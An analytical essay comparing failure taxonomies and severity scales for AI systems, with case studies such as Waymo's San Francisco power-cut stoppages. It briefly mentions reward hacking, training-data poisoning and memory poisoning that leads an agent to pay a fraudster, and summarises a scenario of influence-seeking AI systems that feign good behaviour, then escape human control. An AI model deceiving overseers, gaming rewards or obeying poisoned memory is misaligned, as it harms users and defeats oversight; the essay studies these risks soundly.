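*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) lists 17 failures that Microsoft compiled with researchers at Harvard. Eleven are intentional, meaning an attacker causes them, for example by contaminating the training data or copying a model through repeated queries. The other six are unintentional and include reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend, and errors on blurred or tilted images.

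The list gives engineers, lawyers and policymakers a common vocabulary, and all of them care whether someone meant to cause a failure. Intent is less relevant when a program receives the output, because the output may be identical either way. For example, a model might misread an X-ray because of noise in the image. If an attacker added the noise, the list classifies this as a "perturbation attack" that damages the system's integrity. If the scanner produced the noise, the list classifies it as a "common corruption" that damages safety.

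Some entries also overlap. If a company tests its invoice model only on domestic invoices and it then fails on foreign ones, the failure fits both "distributional shifts", which describes a change in the inputs, and "incomplete testing", which describes an omission by the developers. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) introduces a later list for agents as a continuation of this work.

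In *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, Scott and Yampolskiy (2019) record the stage of development, from concept and design to operation and decommissioning, as well as the consequences, how deliberate the failure was and how easily someone could have prevented it. One incident can have several stages. For example, they assign the overdoses from the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to design, development and operation. Giving one event several labels is not a defect if the labels are descriptors rather than exclusive classes. Scott and Yampolskiy draw this distinction when they discuss an older scheme.

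The stage at which a fault is introduced can suggest how many replicas it affects, since every copy inherits a design fault while a mistake in operation may affect only one server. But an operational mistake can affect more than that, as when Anthropic's faulty TPU configuration affected three models.

### Behaviour in the record of a run

The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) covers groups of language-model agents that work on a task together. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) bases the taxonomy on traces, which are records of the messages and actions in a run. MAST sorts 14 failure modes into three categories and relates them to stages of a run rather than stages of development.

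| Category | Examples of failure modes |
|---|---|
| System design | An agent disobeys the task specification, repeats a step or loses the conversation history |
| Inter-agent misalignment | An agent fails to ask for clarification or ignores another agent's input |
| Task verification | The agents stop too early, or check the result badly or not at all |

The researchers used Cohen's kappa to test whether people apply the labels the same way. Like CAPA, it divides the agreement beyond chance by the largest possible agreement beyond chance. Experts reached 0.88, and agreement was 0.79 on systems the researchers had not used to build the taxonomy. A language model labelled most of the 1,642 traces in the final collection, and its agreement with the experts was 0.77.

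*Ask Your Advisor* (2026), which applies MAST to other agents, cites 94% accuracy for the same comparison between model and experts. If accuracy here means the share of labels that matched, a kappa of 0.77 implies that about 74% would have matched by chance, probably because most failure modes are absent from most traces.

Agreement may be lower when annotators have to choose one main category. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators used four categories derived from MAST and reached a kappa of 0.62 on which category was the main one. The study used different traces and a version of kappa for more than two people, so the figures are not directly comparable.

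Even perfect agreement on a label would not establish the cause, because similar behaviour can have different root causes, as Cemri and colleagues accept. Suppose one agent reads an invoice and another approves the payment without accounting for the deposit. The first agent may have withheld that information, the second may have ignored it, or the software may have dropped part of the conversation. MAST has a separate mode for each, but a trace may not contain enough evidence to choose between them. If a third agent then approves the wrong total, the run also has a verification failure.

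Later work treats such overlaps as normal. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied 3,211 failed runs and allowed for several errors in each. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) disputes that a failure in a multi-agent system has only one correct attribution.

MAST's verification modes can explain why a group's own checks missed an error, but they do not record whether the user received a warning. That needs a separate entry, because *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, found that faulty runs often finish without any clear error signal.

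MAST is also weak on failures outside the conversation. *AgentRx* (2026), a method for diagnosing failed runs, has the labels "System Failure" and "Guardrails Triggered", which have no equivalent in MAST, so an outage or a blocked request may have no suitable MAST label. *Ask Your Advisor* applied MAST only to failed runs with a usable trace, so its counts would have excluded any outage that prevented the software from keeping one.

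### Two lists that mix causes with effects

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is an older engineering method in which a team lists how each part could fail, what effects the failure would have and how to prevent it. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) adapt it to AI in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*. Their table has 12 failure modes, each with typical causes, detection signals and controls, but no column for effects. For a failed tool, for example, the causes include timeouts and changed interfaces, and the signals include a jump in tool errors. The controls include a circuit breaker, which stops requests to a tool that keeps failing.

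They place the modes on four levels: technical components, the loop in which an agent plans and acts, the agent's conduct, and the network of agents and its governance. A failure can involve more than one level, and they say a severe incident may span all four.

The modes overlap because some are causes and others are effects. If an attacker plants a false bank account in an agent's memory and the agent later pays it, the event is both "memory poisoning" and an "unsafe action". Pan and colleagues also describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure, which a technician then follows. This incident could fit either the drift row, which lists changed document collections as a cause, or the memory row, which lists the reuse of stale information as a signal.

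A failure can have a detection signal in this table and still not be signalled in the sense of Avižienis and colleagues. Missing citations can warn a user about a particular answer, but a gradual change in the inputs shows up only when engineers compare many cases, perhaps long after the user has acted on a wrong answer.

Pan and colleagues mention "correlation failure" among the network failures. It occurs when agents that use the same model fail together. It has no row in the 12-mode table, although how much a vote can help depends on it. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) reports that two agents with the same model failed together on 36.3% of missions, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures were independent. If both failed equally often, each failed on about 38% of missions, and roughly 95% of one agent's failures were shared by the other. Agents with models from different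 companies also failed together more often than expected from independent failures.

*Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes seven fault classes for replicated agents that share a log of evidence. The last column of the table applies the terms of Avižienis and colleagues and is an interpretation, not part of He and Yu's paper.

| Class | Meaning | Place in the chain from fault to failure |
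|---|---|---|
| Crash-stop | A replica stops | Failure |
| Stale evidence | A replica reads a version of the log that lags behind the others | Fault or error |
| Hallucinated premise | The model asserts something that no evidence in the log supports | Error |
| Poisoned belief | A wrong or unchecked belief enters one replica's memory and spreads | Error that spreads |
| Model divergence | Replicas reason differently, even from the same information | Possibly none |
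| Verifier error | A checker approves an unsafe action or rejects a safe one | Failure of the checker |
| Rollback-triggering fault | An action fails in the outside world, and the system must undo both the action and the beliefs behind it | Failure, defined by its remedy |

One payment can lead to failures in four of these classes, so counting each failure separately would make one incident look like four. A replica reads an old part of the log and misses that an order was cancelled (stale evidence). It concludes that the payment is due and passes this on (poisoned belief). A checker approves the payment (verifier error), the bank rejects it, and the system has to undo its records (rollback-triggering fault).

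Model divergence may not be a fault, since He and Yu's own method lets replicas word their reasoning differently as long as their decisions are compatible.

The definition of stale evidence also leaves a gap, because it compares a replica with the shared log, which He and Yu treat as the single source of truth. If the purchase records that feed the log are out of date, every replica is up to date with the log and still wrong. A premise based on those records does not count as hallucinated either, because the log supports it. He and Yu tested their method only in a preliminary simulation, which does not show how well the classes fit real incidents.

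### Errors across replicated outputs

*The AADL Error Library* (Procter and Feiler, 2018) takes a different approach, with error types that describe what a component delivers but not why. Engineers use AADL, the Architecture Analysis and Design Language, to describe the parts of a system, such as an aircraft's electronics, and how they connect. They attach error types to the connections, and software traces how an error would spread. "Error" here covers wrong outputs, which Avižienis and colleagues call failures.

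Procter and Feiler argue that a component's behaviour depends only on the input it receives, so it responds to a wrong input in the same way wherever that input came from. They add that the list of possible causes is endless, while the list of observable effects can be complete at a given level of detail. They also cite Walter and Suri's argument that sorting by cause can put the same fault in different classes in different systems.

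The library has four families of error types: service errors (missing or unexpected items), value errors, timing errors and replication errors. Replication errors concern items that exist in several copies, which the library calls replicates. They may be one sensor reading sent to several components, or the outputs of redundant components. These are the definitions that matter most for a vote:

| Term | Definition | In the invoice system |
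|---|---|---|
| Detectable | The available information is enough to detect the error | Text arrives where a number should be |
| Undetectable | Only an observer who knows the correct output could detect it | One copy reports 1,420 euros instead of 1,240, and nothing else is known |
| Symmetric | The error is present in all replicates | All three copies report 1,420 |
| Asymmetric | The error is not present in all replicates | One copy reports 1,420 and two report 1,240 |

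Comparing replicates can reveal an asymmetric error but not a wrong value that they all share. An asymmetric error can also be one of timing. In one aircraft project, engineers found that location data travelled along two paths, one much slower than the other.

The definition of a symmetric value error has an ambiguity that matters for voting. Procter and Feiler's prose requires every replicate to be in error. Their formula also requires the values to match. For some item i, with v(j) as the value in replicate j and V as the set of correct values,

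v(j) = v(k) for all replicates j and k, and v(j) is not in V

Three copies that report totals of 1,420, 1,204 and 1,402 euros meet the prose definition but not the formula, while three that all report 1,420 meet both. A voter would miss the error only when the totals match, so the formula is more useful to a designer who wants to know whether a comparison will reveal the error.

The library separates asymmetric value errors into exact and approximate errors, depending on how equality is tested. An exact test suits a payment total, where any difference matters. For written output, the designer has to supply a test for whether two texts mean the same thing.

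Procter and Feiler acknowledge that describing effects alone has limits. They say that leaks of private data have no equivalent among traditional safety errors, whereas Microsoft's list covers several attacks that cause such leaks. A symmetric error also shows that the replicates went wrong together on one occasion, but it doesn't show what they had in common.

The next table applies the three questions about warnings, observers and replicas to each scheme.

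| Scheme | What it mainly records | Is the failure signalled? | Do all observers see the same? | Do other replicas share it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's 2019 list | Cause and intention | Not recorded | Not recorded | Not recorded |
| Scott and Yampolskiy | Consequences, intention, preventability and stage of development | Not recorded | Not recorded | Not recorded |
| MAST | Behaviour in a trace | Only whether the agents' own checks failed | Not recorded | Not recorded |
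| AI-FMEA | Causes and effects together | Lists signals that engineers could monitor | Not recorded | Named as a network failure, but without a row |
| Seven fault classes | Several links between fault and failure | Only through errors by the checker | Partly, through model divergence | Partly, when a belief spreads |
| AADL Error Library | Effects | Yes, for value errors | Yes | Yes, but not why |

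### Four cases classified

An engineer can avoid most of the overlaps by recording effects and causes as separate attributes of one event, as the table below does for four cases. The attributes come from published schemes, but their combination is not a published standard. Domain and signalling come from Avižienis and colleagues, and symmetry comes from the AADL library, in the broad sense used in the library's prose. Persistence describes how long the cause stays active and whether repeating the request would help. The table leaves out severity, which depends on what people use the output for. A question mark means the entry is uncertain.

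| Attribute | Serving bug on some machines | Circle error in agents' programs | Stale source read by all reviewers | Provider outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | Content | Content | Content (?) | Timing: no output |
| Signalled? | No | No | No, unless a program checks the record's date | Usually, by an error message or a timeout (?) |
| Across replicas | Asymmetric | Symmetric among copies of one program, asymmetric among versions | Symmetric (?) | Symmetric if all replicas use that provider (?) |
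| Shared cause | The same faulty software or settings on the affected machines | The same wrong formula, of uncertain origin (?) | The outdated source | The provider |
| Persistence | Until repaired, though a repeated request may succeed | Permanent for the affected inputs | Until someone updates the source | Until service returns |
| Would voting mask it? | Often, if most copies run on healthy machines (?) | Never among copies, sometimes among versions (?) | No | No, unless enough copies run elsewhere |

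The last entry for the serving bug is uncertain because Anthropic did not publish a test of voting during its incidents. Voting should help when only one copy in three reaches a faulty machine, but Anthropic's routing tended to send follow-up requests to the same server.

The circle error has a clear effect but an uncertain origin. Ron and colleagues mostly attribute it to the specification, but the agents may instead have learned to use the wrong formula in training. The remedy depends on the cause, because a better specification would not necessarily correct a learned habit. The entry on voting is based on the inference that 18 of the 48 programs contained the error, so the result depends on which programs vote and how many.

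The domain of the stale-source failure depends on where the engineer looks. In the database it is a timing failure, because the record was correct yesterday and its update is late. To the reviewers it is a wrong value, which the AADL library classifies as "stuck" because it repeats when it should have changed. The failure may not be symmetric, since some real reviewers might notice that the record looks wrong, although a few suspicious reviewers would still be outvoted. The simulations in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* could not test whether reviewers would notice.

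An outage of the whole service is the easiest failure to classify. Providers can also lose one region or drop only some requests, which makes the failure asymmetric. A client that receives no error message may not be able to tell a dead service from a slow one. Software that switches to a weaker model during an outage can replace a signalled omission with a wrong answer and no error message.

The last row also assumes that the voter works. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) models three replicas and a voter, and shows that adding agents cannot make the system fail less often than the voter does. If the voter and one replica run on the same provider's servers, an outage there stops the vote even when the other two replicas, hosted elsewhere, have the right total.

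## How should severity be graded when many copies can fail at once?

A failure's severity depends on its consequences, which can differ even when the fault is the same. A bad rule for reading invoices might lead to a phone call at one company and the loss of the main supplier at another. If every copy of a model has the rule, the consequences also depend on how many copies apply it before someone notices.

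### Scales and permitted probabilities

Avižienis and colleagues define only the two ends of the severity scale, minor and catastrophic. Designers choose the levels in between for each application, usually with a maximum acceptable probability for each level. They also choose what to measure, such as the length of an outage, the danger to life or the kind of information disclosed.

Aviation has one of the most developed severity scales, which the US Federal Aviation Administration sets out for large aeroplanes in advisory circular AC 25.1309-1B (2024).

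| Failure condition | Typical effect | Permitted average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some extra work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, much more work, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aeroplane | About 1 in a billion |

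A model that handled one request an hour and got one in 100 wrong would exceed even the limit for minor conditions, unless other parts of the system caught most of its errors.

The scale grades what happens to the aeroplane rather than to the part that failed. Losing one display may be minor if the pilots have another. US rules also require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is, which guards against some shared causes of failure within one aeroplane. But the probabilities are averages for a single aeroplane, so they don't show whether a hundred aeroplanes would have the same problem in the same hour.

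### One wrong answer, four outcomes

Suppose one copy of the invoice model reads 1,240 euros as 1,420. The copy makes this error in every row of this table, but the result for the system ranges from no failure to an overpayment.

| Outcome | What happens | Consequence for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Masked | Two other copies report 1,240, and the voter returns that total | None |
| Reduced service | Only one other copy is running and it reports 1,240, so the voter sends the invoice to a person | The payment is a day late |
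| Safe stop | The program halts the whole payment run when copies disagree | Nobody receives any money that day |
| Unnoticed | The other copies make the same mistake | The supplier receives 180 euros too much |

Engineers need to grade a failure twice, once for the component and once for the service. The component's grade shows what could happen without redundancy. An error masked by the other copies harms nobody today, but it would matter if the same copy failed again while another was down for repair.

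The ranking of outcomes by severity can also change. Stopping 3,000 payments to prevent an overpayment of 180 euros may do more harm than the overpayment, especially if the run includes wages. But an unnoticed error can repeat. If the model's misreadings cause 500 such overpayments a month, they total 90,000 euros.

### Multiplying scores

Teams using failure mode and effects analysis usually rank failures by scoring each one from 1 to 10 on severity, occurrence (how often it happens) and detection (how hard it is to catch in time). They multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000, and deal with the failures with the highest numbers first. The scores below are invented for the invoice system.

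| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy stops answering | 2 | 6 | 1 | 12 |
| One copy misreads a total | 5 | 6 | 3 | 90 |
| The system pays a fraudster's account | 9 | 2 | 5 | 90 |

The last two failures are not equally serious, even though they have the same priority number. The scores are ranks, so they give an order but not the distance between one score and the next. Suppose an occurrence score of 2 means one invoice in a million and a score of 6 means one in 500. A failure that scores 6 is then 2,000 times as frequent as one that scores 2, though its score is only three times as high. If a misread total costs 180 euros and a fraudulent payment costs 50,000, the expected losses per million invoices, before any checks, are 360,000 euros for misreadings and 50,000 for fraud. In 2019 the American and German car industries replaced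 the priority number in their joint handbook with a table of action priorities that gives most weight to severity.

The method also scores each failure as if everything else were working. The misread total has a detection score of 3 because the team expects the other two copies to expose it. If all three copies have learned the same mistake, the vote won't expose it, so the detection score should be 10, which raises the priority number from 90 to 300. The team can correct this only if someone thinks of the common cause. It can then give "all copies misread the same layout" its own row and use a beta factor to estimate how often it happens.

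Pan and colleagues' version of this analysis for AI lists failure modes without scoring them. For safety violations, they suggest multiplying the probability of a violation by its expected severity. This avoids multiplying ranks, but expected severity is hard to estimate because, as they note, most failures of AI agents are harmless and a few are catastrophic. A short test may include none of the catastrophic failures, which account for most of the risk.

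### When minor failures coincide

An average can also hide the difference between scattered failures and simultaneous ones. Suppose a company runs 1,000 driverless cars, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping in traffic on any given day, so one car stops per day on average. If the cars fail independently, ten or more will stop on the same day about once in nine million days. If a common cause instead makes all 1,000 stop together once in 1,000 days, the average is still one a day.

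If harm were proportional to the number of stopped cars, the average harm would also be the same. But other drivers can go around one stopped car, while a hundred may block the detours as well. Suppose n cars that stop on the same day do n² units of harm. Independent stops then do about 2 units of harm a day on average. Simultaneous stops do a million units once in 1,000 days, which averages 1,000 units a day, or 500 times as much. The square is only an illustration, but simultaneous failures do more harm on average whenever each additional stopped car does more harm than the one before. Engineers who multiply probability by expected severity capture this effect only if they apply the calculation to the whole fleet rather than to each car separately.

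### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at intersections and in traffic lanes.

Waymo's robotaxis made 1,593 stops in which a car stood still for at least two minutes and, by the definition of the state's Public Utilities Commission, could not proceed without outside help. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but Waymo (2026) reported to the commission that only 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., so some cars stopped more than once. Waymo's filing doesn't give the number of different cars that stopped or the largest number that stood still at the same moment.

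In over 96% of these 1,593 stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Someone had to retrieve the car in the other 64 or so, and SFCTA counts at least 63 such cases. Waymo says that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

The cars could generally recognize a dark traffic light. Waymo had programmed them to treat one as a four-way stop, and according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 that day. But a car sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. Waymo had added these checks as a precaution when its service was new, and they had worked in smaller outages. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose far above normal, and some cars stood at intersections while they waited.

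The Voice of San Francisco reported from a city hearing in March 2026 that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants. The company declined to give the ratio of assistants to cars. Even if all 70 had been on duty and handling only San Francisco, 829 simultaneous requests would have meant almost 12 for each assistant. If each answer took a minute, the last cars would have waited about 12 minutes instead of the one minute a single car would have waited.

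The cars that waited were doing what their designers intended. The weakness was in a resource they all shared, which many of them needed at once because of the power cut. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) points to another possible shared cause, since the outage also disrupted mobile networks and could have cut cars off from their remote staff. In its filing, Waymo attributes the delays to the volume of requests.

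A stopped car usually makes one passenger late, but the stoppages had more serious consequences for the city, according to SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The agency identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others obstructed fire crews on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. A public transit vehicle lost 41 minutes. The agency does not attribute any deaths or injuries to the stoppages, but it warns that the records are incomplete and that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

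The emergency arrangements failed along with the cars. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold. At the hearing, Waymo blamed these delays on the same surge in requests. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive directly, including about a car that was blocking a fire engine.

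Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m., but this did not immediately clear the cars from the streets, and most of the reported incidents came between 6 and 8 p.m. Engineers may call a car fail-safe if it stops when it is uncertain. This assumes that a stopped car won't seriously disrupt traffic, which is reasonable for one car but can be false when several hundred stop.

### Repairs and later stoppages

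Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. The company can also mark an area as having a power cut, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. This should shorten the queue of requests, but if the cars proceed more readily and the new rule is wrong in some situation, every car in the area may make the same mistake while moving.

The city wants emergency plans to meet stricter requirements as fleets grow. Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told Reuters that regulators should also require proof that cars would cope with an earthquake, as reported in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). California adopted new rules in April 2026. According to CDLLife, they require companies to answer first responders within 30 seconds and let the state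 limit the size of a fleet when public safety requires it. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* traces one of the rules, the duty to direct a fleet away from an emergency area, to a 2024 law that predates the power cut.

Smaller group stoppages followed. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* reports that about a dozen Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after fireworks on 4 July 2026, and that some ran out of battery power. In November the company paused all service in San Francisco before a series of storms. *Monday Morning Headlines* (Barmann, 2026) notes that its cars had caused traffic backups during floods the week before. Avižienis and colleagues call an intentional halt like this a service shutdown rather than an outage. Customers lose the service either way, but a company that stops early can park its cars before they block a road.

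### When every model fails the same person

Failures can also do more harm when they all affect the same person. If one company's speech recognition can't understand a caller, the caller can try another company's, but there is no alternative when every available system fails for that caller, even if each is highly accurate on average.

In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) call an outcome homogeneous when all the models are right about a person or all are wrong, and call the second case systemic failure. They examined commercial systems for text, images and speech on 11 datasets and found that systemic failure was more common than it would be if models with the same error rates failed independently.

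Toups and colleagues also found that improving a model rarely made systemic failure much less common. Suppose three models serve 1,000 people. Model A fails 100 of them, and the other two models also fail 60 of those 100. If engineers correct 30 of A's errors among the other 40 people, its error rate falls from 10% to 7%, but all three models still fail the same 60 people. In a separate test on images of skin disease, they found racial disparities in the models' joint outcomes that did not appear among human dermatologists.

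Later work partly supports the concern. In the hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, many applicants got no interviews. But in Peng and Garg's theoretical model (*Monoculture in Matching Markets*, 2024), more applicants get their first choice of employer when all employers use the same algorithm, because fewer strong candidates collect several offers. When the number of jobs is fixed, shared errors mainly change who is left without one. In speech recognition and medical diagnosis, which have no such limit, a shared error can deprive one person of the service without giving it to anyone else.

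A severity scale that grades each wrong answer separately would miss the harm to people whom every available system serves incorrectly. To include that harm, an assessor has to ask how many such people there are and whether they can still turn to a human.

### Correlated automation failure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes a "correlated automation failure", in which failures across many systems might become impossible to recover from. Society gradually hands over important work to AI systems, some of which have learned to seek influence. These systems behave well only while it helps them gain influence. Then a shock such as a war, cyberattack or natural disaster pushes a few systems into conditions unlike those of their training, and they fail. Their failures worsen the disturbance, which pushes more systems into unfamiliar conditions.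 The influence-seeking systems stop cooperating in the confusion, and people can no longer regain control.

He adds that people may not respond until a clear warning arrives, and that correcting small failures quickly could prevent medium-sized warnings from occurring. This is an argument for recording masked failures, because a redundant system can hide a growing problem until it exceeds what the system can mask. San Francisco did have an earlier warning in June 2025, when its dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times during another emergency. The calls lasted 38 minutes in total and did not get an effective response.

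Replying to Christiano in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson read him as claiming that more capable agents would take ever more from the people they work for. Hanson argued that economic research on such relationships gives no reason to expect losses on that scale. Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, answered that this research neither supports nor contradicts Christiano, because economists have seldom modelled agents far more capable than their employers and often assume that contracts are enforceable. This exchange is about how much control agents could gain and does not settle how many would fail together, which depends on the causes they share.

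The power cut resembles one step in Christiano's account. It put many cars in an unusual situation at once, and the cars that stopped added to the congestion, which may have caused further stops. But Waymo restored service in most of the city the next day, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that the cars were seeking influence. The event is evidence that automated systems can fail together under stress, but it is weak evidence on whether people would be unable to recover.

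### How official schemes count simultaneous failures

Official definitions of AI incidents mostly grade the harm that results, so their treatment of simultaneous failures depends on what counts as one incident.

| Scheme | Threshold or measure | Treatment of simultaneous failures |
|---|---|---|
| OECD definitions, used in its common reporting framework of 2025 | An AI disaster disrupts a community and may exceed its capacity to cope | An incident may be a series of events and involve several AI systems |
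| European Union's AI Act, with draft guidance on serious incidents from 2025 | Companies normally have 15 days to report a serious incident, but two days for a "widespread infringement" | One test for "widespread" is the same operator's infringements occurring at the same time in at least three member states |
| California's law on frontier AI, in force since 2026 | A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage | The harm must arise from "a single incident" |
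| California's count of driverless-car stoppages | Each stop of at least two minutes in which the car cannot proceed without help | Each stop counts separately |

Suppose a fault in a widely used model seriously injures one person in each of 60 cities on the same day. The number of injuries exceeds the threshold in California's frontier AI law only if they count as one incident. Even then, the fault might not qualify, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk covers only certain kinds of model behaviour. The OECD definition allows an assessor to group the injuries but gives no numerical rule for doing so. The European test for a widespread infringement counts countries, so a fault that stopped every car in one city would not meet it. That fault could still qualify for the two-day deadline if it seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure.

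The stoppage count doesn't show how many cars were stopped at once, because 1,593 stops spread over a year would produce the same total as 1,593 in one evening. A more informative measure would be the largest number of cars stopped at the same time in one area. The regulator could calculate it from the time, place and duration of each stop. San Francisco has asked for such details to plan for emergencies, but it cannot see the full reports because Waymo claims they are confidential.
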